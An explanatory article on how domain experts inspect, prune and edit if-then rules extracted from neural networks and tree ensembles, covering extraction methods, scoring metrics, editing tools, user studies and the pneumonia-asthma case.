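# Expert review of rules extracted from machine-learning models: pruning, bias and checks against several models

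## What an extracted rule is and what verifying it can mean

Rule extraction methods turn a trained machine-learning model into if-then statements a person can read. The model might predict which patients will return to hospital or which card payments are fraudulent. Each rule assigns a prediction to every case that meets its conditions, such as "if a pump runs hot and has more than 5,000 hours on it, predict a failure." Domain experts such as doctors, engineers or fraud analysts then read the list, delete some rules, change others, and treat what remains as verified. How far that verification can be trusted depends on how the rules were produced and what the expert could check. Most of the direct evidence on the practice comes from medicine and from user studies with students or data scientists, so it may not apply to engineers or fraud analysts.

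People extract rules from neural networks and tree ensembles because these models are hard to interpret directly. A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the values in the layer before and passes the result through a fixed function, and training sets the weights. In *DeepRED* (2016), Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen trained a small network to tell a handwritten 1 from other digits. It passes 784 pixel values through layers of ten, five and two units. Even this network has 7,900 weights, and hardly any of them means anything on its own. A single decision tree is a flowchart of questions that anyone can follow, but an ensemble adds up the outputs of hundreds of trees, so no one tree accounts for the prediction.

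Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, give this example of a rule: a person who is aged 18 to 33, is single or lives unmarried with a partner, and rents their home is more likely to frequent bars and night clubs. González, Loza Mencía and Fürnkranz (2017), in *Re-Training Deep Neural Networks to Facilitate Boolean Concept Extraction*, point out that a reader can take such rules one at a time, with little to keep in mind, and can prune them more flexibly than the branches of a tree.

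### Three routes from a network to rules

Researchers sort extraction methods by how much they use the network's internal structure. Decompositional methods work through its units and layers, pedagogical methods use only its inputs and outputs, and eclectic methods mix the two. *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) counted 81 distinct methods, the earliest from 1988, and found that most suit only shallow networks.

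DeepRED is decompositional and works backwards from the output. It runs the training cases through the network and records how strongly each hidden unit responds. It then uses these responses, not the raw weights, to grow a decision tree that predicts the network's output from the last hidden layer, and reads rules off that tree. For each condition in those rules, such as "unit 2 is above 0.5", it grows another tree that predicts from the previous layer whether the condition holds, and it repeats this down to the inputs. Finally, it substitutes each layer's rules into the next and deletes contradictions and repetitions.

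González and colleagues show the steps on a tiny network that computes "A or B". The tree for the output predicts true if unit 2 is off or unit 1 is on. Further trees show that unit 2 is off when A is 0 and B is 1, and that unit 1 is on when A is 1. Substituting these conditions into the output rule gives a rule that predicts true if A is 1 or B is 1.

The substitution step can require too much memory or time on larger problems. Of the 141 runs that Zilke and colleagues report on five networks, 65 hit the limit of 10,000 megabytes of memory or 24 hours of computing. One of the five networks computed whether an odd number of eight switches were on. DeepRED reproduced it perfectly, but with 128 rules of eight conditions each, which is close to useless for a human reviewer. *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* (2021) introduced a faster algorithm, ECLAIRE, because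 earlier decompositional methods either handled only a single hidden layer or became intractable as networks and data grew.

TREPAN, described in Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1996), builds a decision tree that imitates a network without examining the network's internals. It submits cases to the network and grows the tree from the predictions. An ordinary decision tree has less data for its later splits, because each split divides the remaining cases. TREPAN generates extra cases that satisfy all the conditions so far and submits those too, so in Craven and Shavlik's experiments each split was based on at least 1,000 cases. It always expands the branch with the most potential to improve the tree's agreement with the network, estimated as the share of cases reaching that branch times the rate of disagreement there. Because TREPAN draws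 each feature separately, the generated cases can contain combinations that never occur, and González and colleagues note that a network's reaction to implausible inputs may not be meaningful. In a comparison they cite, the variant of TREPAN that generated no cases did best.

RxREN is harder to classify. The program switches off one input at a time and collects the cases that the network then gets wrong. It discards inputs whose absence makes little difference. For each remaining input and each class, it finds the range of values among the collected cases. It then combines each class's ranges into a rule and removes conditions that contribute little. Schlegel, Cakmak and Keim (2020), in *ModelSpeX*, describe RxREN as sampling combined with a decomposition of neuron weights, which would make it a mixed method. El Mekkaoui and colleagues and Zilke and colleagues both class it as pedagogical,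 and they seem to be right, since switching off an input doesn't require looking at the weights. Re-RX is a clearer example of a mixed method, because it first simplifies the network from the inside and then fits a tree to what is left.

None of this yet extends to the largest models. In *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation*, Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich (2026) observe that rule-based approximations of very complex models tend either to lose faithfulness or to become complex themselves. Their method covers only part of a model. It finds single internal activations that determine whether a language model gets a sum right, and gives each one a rule that predicts when the activation matters. The rules are built from conditions such as "first operand divisible by 3".

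### RuleFit, step by step

Much work on expert review starts from tree ensembles instead of neural networks, and in particular from RuleFit, Friedman and Popescu's four-step method.

1. Grow a few hundred small decision trees by boosting. Each new tree trains on a random part of the data and corrects some of the error that the earlier trees left.
2. Turn every path that starts at the root of a tree into a rule by joining the conditions along it with "and". Paths may stop at any node below the root, not only at the tips, so a tree with $t$ tips gives $2(t-1)$ rules. Their experiments used 500 trees with six tips each, hence 5,000 rules.
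3. Turn each rule into a variable $r_k(x)$ that equals 1 for a case that meets all the conditions and 0 for any other case.
4. Fit a regression on these variables with a penalty on the size of the weights, a technique known as the lasso.

The last step chooses the weights $a_k$ that minimise

$$\sum_{i} L\Big(y_i,\; a_0 + \sum_{k} a_k r_k(x_i)\Big) + \lambda \sum_{k} |a_k|$$

where $y_i$ is the true outcome of case $i$, $L$ measures the prediction error, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Since every non-zero weight costs something, the regression sets most of them to exactly zero. About 10% of the rules survived in the experiments, or some 500 out of 5,000. (The full method also admits the original variables as plain linear terms, because rules approximate straight-line relations poorly.) Across 100 simulated data sets RuleFit was on average slightly more accurate than the tree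 ensembles it competed with. Fokkema (2017), in *Fitting Prediction Rule Ensembles with R Package pre*, reached accuracy similar to that of random forests, a standard tree ensemble, with fewer variables on four benchmark data sets.

The regression penalty falls hardest on rules that cover very few or nearly all cases. The remaining rules are usually ranked by $|a_k|\sqrt{s_k(1-s_k)}$, where $s_k$ is the share of cases covered, which pushes rare rules down again. At equal weight, a rule that covers 1% of cases scores about a fifth of one that covers 40%, so the expert may never see a rare but dangerous pattern. The weights also depend on one another, so deleting one rule changes the weights the others should have. Friedman and Popescu warn that a variable with no effect on the outcome can become useful once an important variable that correlates with it leaves the model.

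### Scoring a rule

An invented example with ten pumps is enough to define the usual scores. The model gives each pump a risk between 0 and 1 and predicts a failure if the risk is 0.5 or higher. The extracted rule predicts a failure if the temperature is above 80 °C and the pump has run for more than 5,000 hours. For all other pumps, the default is no failure.

| Pump | Temp. (°C) | Hours | Model's risk | Model predicts | Rule predicts | Outcome |
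|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92 | 7,000 | 0.95 | failure | failure | failed |
| 2 | 88 | 6,500 | 0.85 | failure | failure | failed |
| 3 | 85 | 8,000 | 0.70 | failure | failure | ran on |
| 4 | 76 | 9,000 | 0.60 | failure | none | failed |
| 5 | 83 | 5,500 | 0.40 | none | failure | failed |
| 6 | 84 | 2,000 | 0.30 | none | none | ran on |
| 7 | 70 | 3,000 | 0.20 | none | none | failed |
| 8 | 72 | 6,000 | 0.15 | none | none | ran on |
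| 9 | 68 | 4,000 | 0.10 | none | none | ran on |
| 10 | 65 | 1,000 | 0.05 | none | none | ran on |

*Coverage* is the share of cases that meet the rule's conditions. Pumps 1, 2, 3 and 5 meet them, so coverage is 40%. *Precision* is the share of covered cases that the rule predicts correctly. Three of the four covered pumps failed, so precision is 75%.

*Fidelity* is how often the rules give the same answer as the model. With the default included, the rules and the model agree on every pump except 4 and 5, so fidelity is 80%. Each gets seven of the ten pumps right, though not the same seven.

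*F1* combines precision with the share of true cases found. The rule catches three of the five failures, or 60%, and F1 is the harmonic mean of this share and the precision: 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60) = 0.67. *AUC* measures how well risk scores rank cases. Pairing each of the five pumps that failed with each of the five that kept running gives 25 pairs. The model gives the failed pump the higher risk score in 21 of them, so its AUC is 21/25 = 0.84, compared with 0.5 for random scores.

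All of these figures overstate a rule's quality if they are computed on the data that produced it, so researchers use held-out data, which plays no part in training or editing. Craven and Shavlik did so with records of 303 heart patients. Their network classified 84.5% of the test cases correctly, and the tree that TREPAN extracted from it classified 81.8% correctly. The tree and the network agreed on 94.1% of the cases. An ordinary decision tree trained directly on the diagnoses was correct on 71.0%. So training a network first can help even someone who only wants good rules.

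### True of the model, true of the world, fit to act on

Calling a rule verified can mean that it describes the model correctly, that it describes real pumps or patients correctly, or that people can safely act on it, and each of these claims needs a different check.

Fidelity is whether a rule is *true of the model*. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026), a paper on networks that classify the nodes of a graph, trains its rules on the network's predictions rather than the true labels, so any disagreement with the network counts as a fault of the rules. A program can run this check on any number of cases. Domain knowledge does not help with it, since a cardiologist, for example, cannot tell from reading a rule whether a network behaves that way.

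Checking whether a rule is *true of the world* means measuring its precision on new cases and judging whether the pattern will last. The cardiologist may well know something relevant that is not in the data.

A rule can be true of the model but false of the world, or the reverse. Suppose that one plant, North, had only worn-out pumps when engineers collected the training data, and has since replaced them all. The network still predicts a failure for every pump at North, so the rule "If the pump is at North, predict a failure" describes the model correctly but is wrong about the pumps. Suppose also that pumps which have run dry nearly always fail soon after, but the training data held almost no such pumps, and the network gives them a low risk. The network therefore doesn't follow the rule "If the pump has run dry, predict a failure", even though the rule is correct. An engineer who reads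 both rules will delete the one about North and keep the one about dry running. The resulting list will be useful for engineering but will describe the network poorly.

*Rule Extraction* (Zhou, 2004) showed that this conflict follows from how the two measures are defined. If $f_N$ is the network, $f_R$ the rules and $h$ the truth, fidelity is the share of cases where $f_R = f_N$, and accuracy is the share where $f_R = h$. Where the network is wrong, the rules can match the network or the truth, but not both. For pump 5, the rule correctly predicts a failure that the network misses, and this lowers the rule's fidelity. *NN2Rules* (Lal and Mithal, 2022) extracts rules that agree with the network on every input, so they have exactly the network's accuracy and make all of its mistakes.

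Zhou's remedy is to decide what the rules are for. If they are to replace the network, accuracy counts and fidelity does not. If they are to explain it, fidelity counts, and rules that outperform the network are even a bad sign, because they cannot be showing how it works. This seems right, and it has a consequence for expert review that is easy to miss. Deleting the rule about North improves a rule set that will do the predicting itself. It does nothing to a network that stays in service, which will go on flagging every pump at that plant. (RuleFit largely avoids the problem, since there the weighted rules are the model.)

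A rule can pass both tests and still not be *fit to act on*, which depends on what people will do with it and how serious an error would be. A precision of 75% is good enough for a rule that triggers an hour's inspection but too low for one used to scrap pumps. Acting on a rule can also undo the pattern behind it. A well-known model rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk because hospitals had treated them more intensively, so using that rating to give them less care would remove the reason they did well. No score computed from past records reveals this kind of problem, and the case for human review looks strongest here.

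There are four main views on who or what should decide whether to keep an extracted rule. Mileo (2023), in *Towards a Neuro-Symbolic Cycle for Human-centered Explainability*, holds that domain experts should decide, because they can validate what a program has extracted and add, remove or modify rules. Others hold that a single expert brings errors of their own, such as a preference for rules that merely sound plausible, so the review needs a safeguard, such as hiding the model's estimate until the expert has judged. A third view is that several experts should decide by rating the rules separately under a fixed protocol. The fourth is that a rule should stay if it passes a test of whether it holds up across several separately trained models, whether or not anyone finds it convincing.

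## How an expert inspects, prunes and adjusts a set of rules

In 2020, Schlegel and colleagues proposed ModelSpeX, a four-step workflow for extracting rules and narrowing them to a short list worth keeping. An analyst states the problem, extracts rules, adjusts them, and saves the result as a *model specification*, the workflow's term for a verified, machine-readable rule set.

### The ModelSpeX workflow

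Schlegel and colleagues illustrate the steps with a fault detector for machines. The detector is a recurrent neural network, a type of network for sequential data. It flags anomalies in sensor measurements taken over time, so that engineers can service a machine before it breaks down.

The analyst first asks whether the network is robust enough to deploy and whether it matches what engineers know. Test scores help assess robustness, but they are weak evidence that the network matches engineers' knowledge, because it can score well by relying on a proxy, something in the data that merely accompanies faults.

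Next, the analyst extracts rules from the sensor data and from the network at two stages of its training. A rule learner run directly on the data gives a basic set. A baseline method that labels each case like its nearest neighbours reaches an F1 of 0.75. The first network overfits, so the analyst shrinks it. The smaller network reaches an F1 of 0.8 after ten passes through the training data and eventually 0.95. The analyst uses RxREN to extract rules from it after ten passes and again after 40. Schlegel and colleagues expect comparisons of such rule sets to show when a network begins to memorise its training data.

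That leaves three sets of rules to compare. The analyst starts with the rules that overlap, reasoning that a network which already scores 0.8 after ten passes must be using them for most cases. Two of these rules combine neighbouring time ranges with a particular value of one attribute, and the analyst recognises a periodic pattern. After the analyst inspects, deletes and changes more rules, the specification contains the rule that there is an anomaly if the time is from 50 to 55 and attribute 1 is at least 0.95.

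Schlegel and colleagues call this an "exemplary usage scenario", and it is not a user study. They don't report how many rules the analyst read or deleted, or on what grounds. The score of 0.95 belongs to the network, and the surviving rule comes with no precision or coverage of its own. So the example makes the procedure clear but is no evidence that the procedure finds the right rules. (The paper also calls for several reviewers and for checks against several models, which later sections take up.)

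### What each edit does to coverage and precision

An expert can delete a rule, drop or add a condition, move a threshold, change the order of the rules, or write a new one. The ten pumps from the previous section can illustrate several of these edits. The rule extracted there predicts a failure if a pump is above 80 °C and has run for more than 5,000 hours.

| Edit | Pumps covered | Coverage | Precision |
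|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 2, 3, 5 | 40% | 75% |
| Drop the condition on hours | 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 | 50% | 60% |
| Lower the temperature threshold to 75 °C | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 50% | 80% |
| Raise the hours threshold to 6,000 | 1, 2, 3 | 30% | 67% |
| Add the condition "fewer than 7,500 hours" | 1, 2, 5 | 30% | 100% |

Loosening a rule never lowers its coverage, and tightening a rule never raises it. Precision can rise or fall in either case, depending on which cases the rule gains or loses. Lowering the temperature threshold adds pump 4, which failed, so coverage and precision both rise. Raising the hours threshold drops pump 5, which also failed, so both fall.

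The edit that sets an upper limit of 7,500 hours has the best precision, 100%, but only because it excludes pump 3. A program that selected edits by precision alone would accept it. An engineer would reject it at once because it implies that pumps become safer with age, which is implausible.

Experts may also edit rules for reasons that no accuracy score reflects. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) gives examples such as changing an age in a rule from 26 to 30, adding a requirement that the person has a job, and removing the condition "gender = male". A lender might well remove the gender condition even if that condition made the rule more precise.

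The order of rules matters only in some rule sets. *RuleMatrix* (Ming, Qu and Bertini, 2018) uses ordered lists, in which a rule applies only to cases that no earlier rule has matched. Moving a rule up the list makes it apply to more cases, although its conditions stay the same. When a rule is deleted, its cases pass to later rules, which may predict something else. In an unordered set where any matching rule raises an alarm, deleting a rule removes only the alarms that no other rule raises.

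Thresholds seem to give people particular trouble. The students in the first study in *Editable XAI* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2026) often asked for help with them. Software can propose values for an expert to adjust. *Rudolf* (Milo, Novgorodov and Tan, 2016) gives a worked example, using a system that updates a card company's fraud rules. One rule flags payments of $110 to $115 made between 18:00 and 18:05, and it misses new frauds of $106 and $107. The system proposes a range of $106 to $115. The expert changes it to $105 to $115, because fraud patterns more often have round limits.

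The rule still flags a legitimate payment made at 18:04, so the system offers to split the rule either by time, to exclude that minute, or by payment type. The expert splits it by type and keeps only the part that covers online payments made without the card's security code, where the fraud is. Excluding 18:04 would have fitted the existing records equally well, but it would not have helped with the next day's payments. The system then proposes a longer time window.

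A new rule can come entirely from outside the data. Milo and colleagues give the example of a warning that fraud will come from a certain internet address in Latvia the following week. An expert can write the rule in advance, but nobody can compute its precision because no past record meets its conditions. Experts also don't have to write rules in a formal language. In *Integrating Domain Knowledge into Process Discovery Using Large Language Models* (Norouzifar, Kourani and colleagues, 2025), experts describe a business process in plain words, a language model turns the description into formal rules about the order of events, and the experts select the plausible ones.

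### Tools for reading and editing rules

RuleMatrix is a tool for reading rules rather than changing them. Each row of its display is a rule and each column is a feature, so all the conditions on age, for example, appear in the same column. In each cell, a shaded band over a small chart of the data marks the range the rule allows. A diagram on the left shows how many cases reach each rule and how many of those it applies to. The right side shows each rule's fidelity and the model's errors on the cases the rule covers. Users can hide rules with low coverage or low precision.

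Ming and colleagues tested the display on nine people, six of them graduate students in computer science, with 20 rules extracted from a diabetes model. At least 16 of the 18 answers to each type of question were correct. Some errors occurred because people confused "29 < x" with "x < 29" in the written answer options. Ming and colleagues had checked readability only for lists of fewer than 60 rules and had not yet validated the tool with experts in any field. The study therefore shows that computer-literate people can navigate a short list of rules, but the participants did not have to judge whether a rule was right.

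The rule editor in EasyMiner, a web-based data-mining system, supports every edit described above. *Editable Machine Learning Models?* explains how a user opens a rule as a row of blocks, adds or removes conditions and values, moves the rule up or down the list, and then rescores the whole list on a chosen data set. In early trials, participants recruited online tended to only delete rules, the easiest edit, so the researchers had to instruct them to try each kind. The logs also suggested that participants found it hard to connect a change in accuracy with their edits, and the editor had no easy way to undo the last step. These observations are informal, and a parallel trial with students produced too few valid submissions for statistical analysis.

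If reviewers elsewhere also prefer to delete rules, their edits will mostly correct one kind of error. Deleting rules from an unordered set can remove false alarms but can never catch a fault that the set had missed. In *A Study on Interaction in Human-In-The-Loop Machine Learning for Text Analytics* (Yang, Kandogan and colleagues, 2019), developers of text-analysis rules said that false alarms were fairly easy to find and fix, but that thinking of other ways to express the same thing was much harder.

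Fanglue, a system used at the payment company Alipay, makes it easier for experts to add conditions to a rule (Qian, Liang and colleagues, 2023, *Fanglue*). It tries every possible next condition, joined to the rule by "and" or "or", and shows the expert a shortlist with scores. An ordinary rule learner would take the condition with the best score, but Fanglue lets the expert choose one with a slightly lower score that makes more sense. Alipay's fraud experts had used the system for more than two years when the paper appeared. The paper's only experiment measures speed, so it does not show whether the experts' choices catch more fraud.

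### RulesLearner and HEIDL: four experts and 188 rules

Yang and colleagues also scored the edited rules on new data. Their tool is called RulesLearner in that paper and HEIDL in *HEIDL* (2019), which is by the same five researchers and evidently reports the same study. Users can rank and filter rules by score, and can remove all rules that contain a senseless condition at once. For each rule, they see up to four sentences that it matches correctly and up to four that it matches wrongly. A "look ahead" button shows how adding the rule would change the scores of the approved set. In a "playground", users can drop or add conditions and see which sentences the rule gains or loses.

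The task was to find sentences about communication between the parties to a contract, such as how to send notices. A neural rule learner had derived 188 weighted rules from 28,174 sentences in 149 of IBM's procurement contracts. Four IBM specialists each worked with the tool for about half an hour and kept between five and eight rules. Two more wrote their own rules in the same interface without seeing the extracted ones. One had similar experience to the first four, and the other had more than ten years. The researchers then scored all the rule sets on 1,259 sentences from 11 contracts that were not IBM's.

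| Rules or model | F1 on the new contracts |
|---|---|
| All 188 extracted rules, with their weights | 0.67 |
| Expert with over ten years' experience, from scratch | 0.56 |
| Best of the four with the tool | 0.55 |
| Neural network (LSTM), depending on its size | 0.36 to 0.44 |
| Top extracted rules, chosen by a program | 0.41 |
| Average of the four with the tool | 0.32 |
| Expert with similar experience, from scratch | 0.22 |
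| Weakest of the four with the tool | 0.11 |

Extracted rules do seem to give experts a head start. Three of the four beat the colleague of similar experience who began with nothing, though one colleague is a thin basis for comparison. The case that their judgement improved the rules is weaker. A program that picked the top rules by their scores on the training data reached 0.41, and only one of the four did better. The untouched set of 188 weighted rules beat every edited set. The researchers wanted to get rid of the weights because people find plain rules easier to understand, and a handful of plain rules is certainly easier to read, but in this study it cost a good deal of accuracy. (The introduction to the RulesLearner paper gives 35.58% to 43.72% as the experts' margin over the neural network. Those figures are the network's own F1 scores.)

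When participants' rules were pooled, the average F1 rose from 0.46 for pairs to 0.52 for groups of three and 0.55 for all four, but the presence of one participant is enough to explain the rise. Yang and colleagues note that this person's rules subsumed everyone else's, and this person alone scored 0.55. Half of the possible pairs include this participant, as do three of the four possible groups of three.

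The participant who scored 0.11 had reached 0.78 on the training contracts. She said she had not worked on this category before, and her screen showed the training score throughout. Yang and colleagues suspect that she chose rules to raise that score, which would mean she overfitted the rules by hand. Fanglue reduces this risk to some extent by scoring its suggestions on a separate validation set.

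### Thinning the list before the expert looks

Nobody can read thousands of rules carefully, so a program usually shortens the list first. The simplest filter sets minimum levels of coverage and precision, and RuleFit's regression also shortens the list. Rule sets already in use often contain many rules they don't need. The fraud-detection firm Feedzai reports in *ARMS* that an automatic search maintained the performance of two clients' systems while keeping only about 50% of the rules in one and 20% in the other.

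Alsowail, Ho and Mackie (2026), in *From MLPs to Logic*, compare several ways of choosing rules. Their rules come from decision trees fitted to the predictions of networks trained on medical data. One method is ablation, which means removing a rule and measuring how far accuracy falls. For a set of 14 rules on breast tumours, they tested the removal of each rule, pair and triple, in 469 experiments. Removing one rule cut accuracy from 89% to 36%. Removing any one of eight others made almost no difference, and removing three more improved accuracy.

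Ablation has a blind spot for rules that duplicate each other. Suppose that two rules catch exactly the same faults. Removing either one changes nothing, so both look redundant, yet removing both loses all those faults. Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, avoid this by averaging a rule's contribution over all the sets it could join:

$$\varphi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq R \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|R|-|S|-1)!}{|R|!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

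Here $R$ is the full set of rules, $S$ is any subset without rule $i$, and $v(S)$ is what the rules in $S$ achieve together. Each of the two duplicates adds the full value when it joins an empty set and nothing when it joins the other duplicate, so each gets half the credit.

In Alsowail and colleagues' version, $v$ is the model's output and not its accuracy. A high value therefore means that a rule moves the predictions a lot, whether or not it moves them in the right direction. It still worked well on their data:

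| | Breast tumours | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 94% | 77% |
| All extracted rules | 89% (14 rules) | 72% (31 rules) |
| Rules with the highest Shapley values | 92% (4 rules) | 73% (8 rules) |

A method that needs less computation, which adds up the importance of the features in each rule, kept 11 diabetes rules and reached only 66% accuracy. The paper gives the same starting accuracy of 89% for the selection experiments and the final test, which suggests that the test cases were also used to choose the rules. If so, the scores after thinning are somewhat too high.

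No expert takes part in this process. The program evaluates a rule by how well it performs on the available records, so it keeps a spurious rule that works on those records. It may also remove rare rules, which are at similar risk in RuleFit's ranking.

### A worked example

Suppose a plant has 1,000 maintenance records, 100 of which show a fault. Three rules raise alarms, and no record triggers more than one. The heat rule raises 50 alarms, of which 45 are correct. The vibration rule raises 40, of which 20 are correct. The site-code rule, which flags every machine with a certain code in its record, raises 30, of which 27 are correct.

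The expert deletes the site-code rule because the code only records which hall a machine is in. She then tightens the vibration rule, which now raises 22 alarms, 18 of them correct. *Recall* in the table is the share of the 100 faults that the rules catch.

| Rule set | Alarms | Correct | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three rules | 120 | 92 | 76.7% | 92% | 0.84 |
| Site-code rule deleted | 90 | 65 | 72.2% | 65% | 0.68 |
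| Vibration rule narrowed as well | 72 | 63 | 87.5% | 63% | 0.73 |

Narrowing the vibration rule avoids 16 false alarms but misses two real faults that the original rule caught, which is a good trade unless a missed fault is very expensive. Deleting the site-code rule looks like a clear mistake because it lowers precision and leaves 27 faults undetected.

Automatic pruning would have done nearly the opposite of what the expert did. The three rules together give the right answer for 964 of the 1,000 records. Removing the site-code rule lowers that number to 940, so ablation would mark the rule as valuable. Removing the vibration rule leaves it at 964, because that rule is wrong as often as it is right, so ablation would mark it as redundant. Shapley values computed on accuracy would give the same result, because the rules never overlap.

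Suppose the company also uses the rules at a second plant, where the same code appears on 30 records but is unrelated to faults. If the heat and vibration rules work as before, they leave 910 records unflagged, including 35 faults, so only about one of the site-code rule's 30 alarms would be correct. The original three rules would then have a precision of 55%, a recall of 66% and an F1 of 0.60. The expert's version, without the site-code rule, would keep its precision of 87.5% and recall of 63%, with an F1 of 0.73. It would miss about one more fault than the original rules but raise about 29 fewer false alarms.

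Her cut is therefore right for the second plant but wrong for the first, at least while whatever makes that hall's machines fail persists. If the second plant doesn't use the code, the rule never raises an alarm there and the cut makes no difference. She can't tell from the 1,000 records whether the cut is right, because that depends on why the code and the faults occurred together.

Qian and colleagues describe a similar problem in fraud detection. In a new scam, the fraudster asks the victim to send several payment codes, so refreshing the code many times within a short period is a sign of fraud. With only a few known cases, a rule learner may choose the transaction amount instead, because it happens to separate those cases perfectly. An expert who knows how the scam works can tell which condition is likely to keep working. That knowledge is the main thing she adds to the scores, and the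 quality of her edit depends on it.

### What happens after an edit

An edited list changes no predictions until someone puts it to use, and there are three main ways to do that.

The simplest option is to let the rules *replace the model*. The edited sets in the HEIDL study work this way, classifying a sentence as communication if any approved rule matches it. GAM Changer, an editor for models made of curves instead of rules, likewise puts the edited model itself into use. The system then runs exactly what the expert approved. However, it loses anything the model had learned that the rules leave out, and the drop from 0.67 to 0.55 or less in the HEIDL study shows that this loss can be large.

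In models such as RuleFit, the analyst can refit the weights of the remaining rules on the same data, so the expert doesn't have to guess how much each rule should count. But Friedman and Popescu's warning about correlated variables applies here. If all the machines in the hall with the site code came from one supplier, a rule about that supplier can take over the deleted rule's weight and keep the spurious pattern in the model. The expert therefore needs to read the list again after refitting.

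The remaining option is to *write the edits back* into the model, which keeps what it has learned about all other cases. The lightest version leaves the model unchanged and corrects its answers. *User Driven Model Adjustment via Boolean Rule Explanations* (2022) stores each edit as the original rule, the expert's version and a transformation between the two. For example, if the expert raises an age limit from 26 to 30, the software can replace a 28-year-old applicant's age with one below 26 before running the model. Teso and colleagues call this a "band-aid" and report that results get worse when the edits differ too much from the model's behavior.

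*FROTE* (2022) changes the training data. It generates artificial cases that follow both the edited rules and the existing data, then retrains the model on them. According to Teso and colleagues, this works even when the edits differ considerably from the model's behaviour. Other methods build the rules into a neural network. Chen and colleagues translate a user's rules into an equivalent network and train it further, which can change the thresholds the user set. Alsowail and colleagues also compile their selected rules into a network but keep the rules fixed, so the network in effect replaces the original model.

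Edits can also contradict each other. One expert may tell the system to approve every applicant over 30 while another tells it to reject everyone without a job. Both rules then apply to a jobless 40-year-old. The experiments in *User Driven Model Adjustment via Boolean Rule Explanations* use only edits that do not conflict. A working system would have to show experts the conflicts and let them decide which rule takes precedence.

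## The view that the expert should decide which rules stay

A hospital's records show which patients died and which recovered under the care they were given, but rarely why doctors chose that care or what would have happened without it. A rule can therefore score well, even on held-out cases shaped by the same habits of care, and still be unfit to act on. The main argument for letting an expert overrule the scores is that people who know those habits can recognize such rules.

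### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project, involving several institutions, that tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. Hospitals would then admit those patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one data set, against 0.77 for logistic regression, which adds up a weighted score for each feature of the patient. A program that learned rules was less accurate than the networks, but people could read its rules. One was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a *lower* risk of dying.

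Doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor in pneumonia. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recalls that the team asked the project's doctors about the rule at the next meeting. They said it was probably a true pattern, and their explanation gives a chain of causes:

1. People with asthma pay attention to their breathing and seek help early.
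2. Hospitals treat them as high-risk and admit them, often directly to intensive care.
3. This care works so well that fewer of them die than other pneumonia patients.
4. The model sees the deaths but not the care, so it learns that asthma lowers the risk.
5. A hospital that used the model to decide on admissions might send asthma patients home, and they would lose the care that had kept them alive.

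In symbols, a model with no information about treatment estimates an average over the treatments $t$ that patients actually received:

$$P(\text{death} \mid \text{asthma}) = \sum_t P(\text{death} \mid \text{asthma}, t)\, P(t \mid \text{asthma})$$

Suppose that 95% of asthma patients go to intensive care, where 5% of them die, and that the other 5% stay at home, where 30% die. (These figures are invented.) Their average death rate is then about 6%, well below the 10.9% death rate among all patients in one of the project's data sets. The admission decision depends on the 30% death rate at home, which hardly affects the average because so few patients stay there.

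Caruana points out that an insurer would be right to use the rule when setting aside money for future care, because the insurer wants to know how many patients will survive under the usual treatment.

The researchers decided against using the neural networks on patients. They knew several ways to repair the asthma problem, but they worried that the networks might have learned similar patterns that nobody could see, for example that pregnancy lowers the risk because pregnant women also receive intensive treatment. They used logistic regression instead, where they could correct the weight for asthma by hand.

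Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the data with a more accurate kind of readable model. It learned the asthma pattern again, and it also rated patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain as lower-risk. Experts can reject only the rules that the extraction method produces, and the rule learner of the 1990s had produced none about chest pain for the doctors to review.

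The doctors' explanation is very plausible, but it rests on their word. Caruana and colleagues state as fact that asthma patients usually went directly to intensive care, while in Caruana's later account the doctors said "probably". Neither account gives the number of patients who went there.

### Editing a model's curves by hand

The readable model was a generalised additive model, or GAM. It predicts a risk $p$ by adding up one contribution per feature:

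$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_k(x_k)$$

Each $f_j$ can be plotted as a curve and inspected. The curve for age subtracts 0.27 from the total for patients under 50 and adds about 0.35 at age 86. A total of −2.2 corresponds to a risk of 10%, and one more point raises that to about 23%. The software usually divides a feature into intervals and gives each a constant score, so the curve is a staircase and each step works like a weighted rule with one condition. The version Caruana and colleagues used also has some terms for pairs of features.

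Because the contributions are added together, a person can redraw one curve without changing the others. To correct the asthma curve, they can set its contribution to zero or make it positive. Caruana advises against removing asthma from the data, presumably because the model could then learn the same pattern from features that correlate with it.

Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability, Then What?*, built GAM Changer, an editor for such curves. The user can select part of a curve and drag it up or down, replace it with a straight line, level it with the score next to it, or set it to zero. Another tool makes the selected part rise or fall throughout while changing it as little as possible.

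Their main example is a model of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, trained on records of 26,564 children from a large hospital. It uses seven measurements, such as temperature and blood pressure, and 83 keywords from the description of the child's complaint. It predicts whether a child received treatment for sepsis, not whether the child had it, so it partly learns the doctors' past habits. Its AUC on held-out data was 0.865.

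A physician on the research team had trained the model and also edited it. The physician shared a screen with three other researchers and discussed the changes with them before making them, so this was not quite one expert deciding alone. These were some of the edits:

| Curve | Pattern | Edit | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Risk peaks at about 96 °F | Draw a straight line from 95 to 96.5 °F | 96 °F is physiologically no worse than 95 °F |
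| Temperature | Risk dips between 103 and 104 °F | Flatten the dip | Doctors may have delayed treatment to see if the fever fell, which makes these children look healthier than they are |
| Breathing rate | Risk falls at very low rates | Level it | No physiological explanation |
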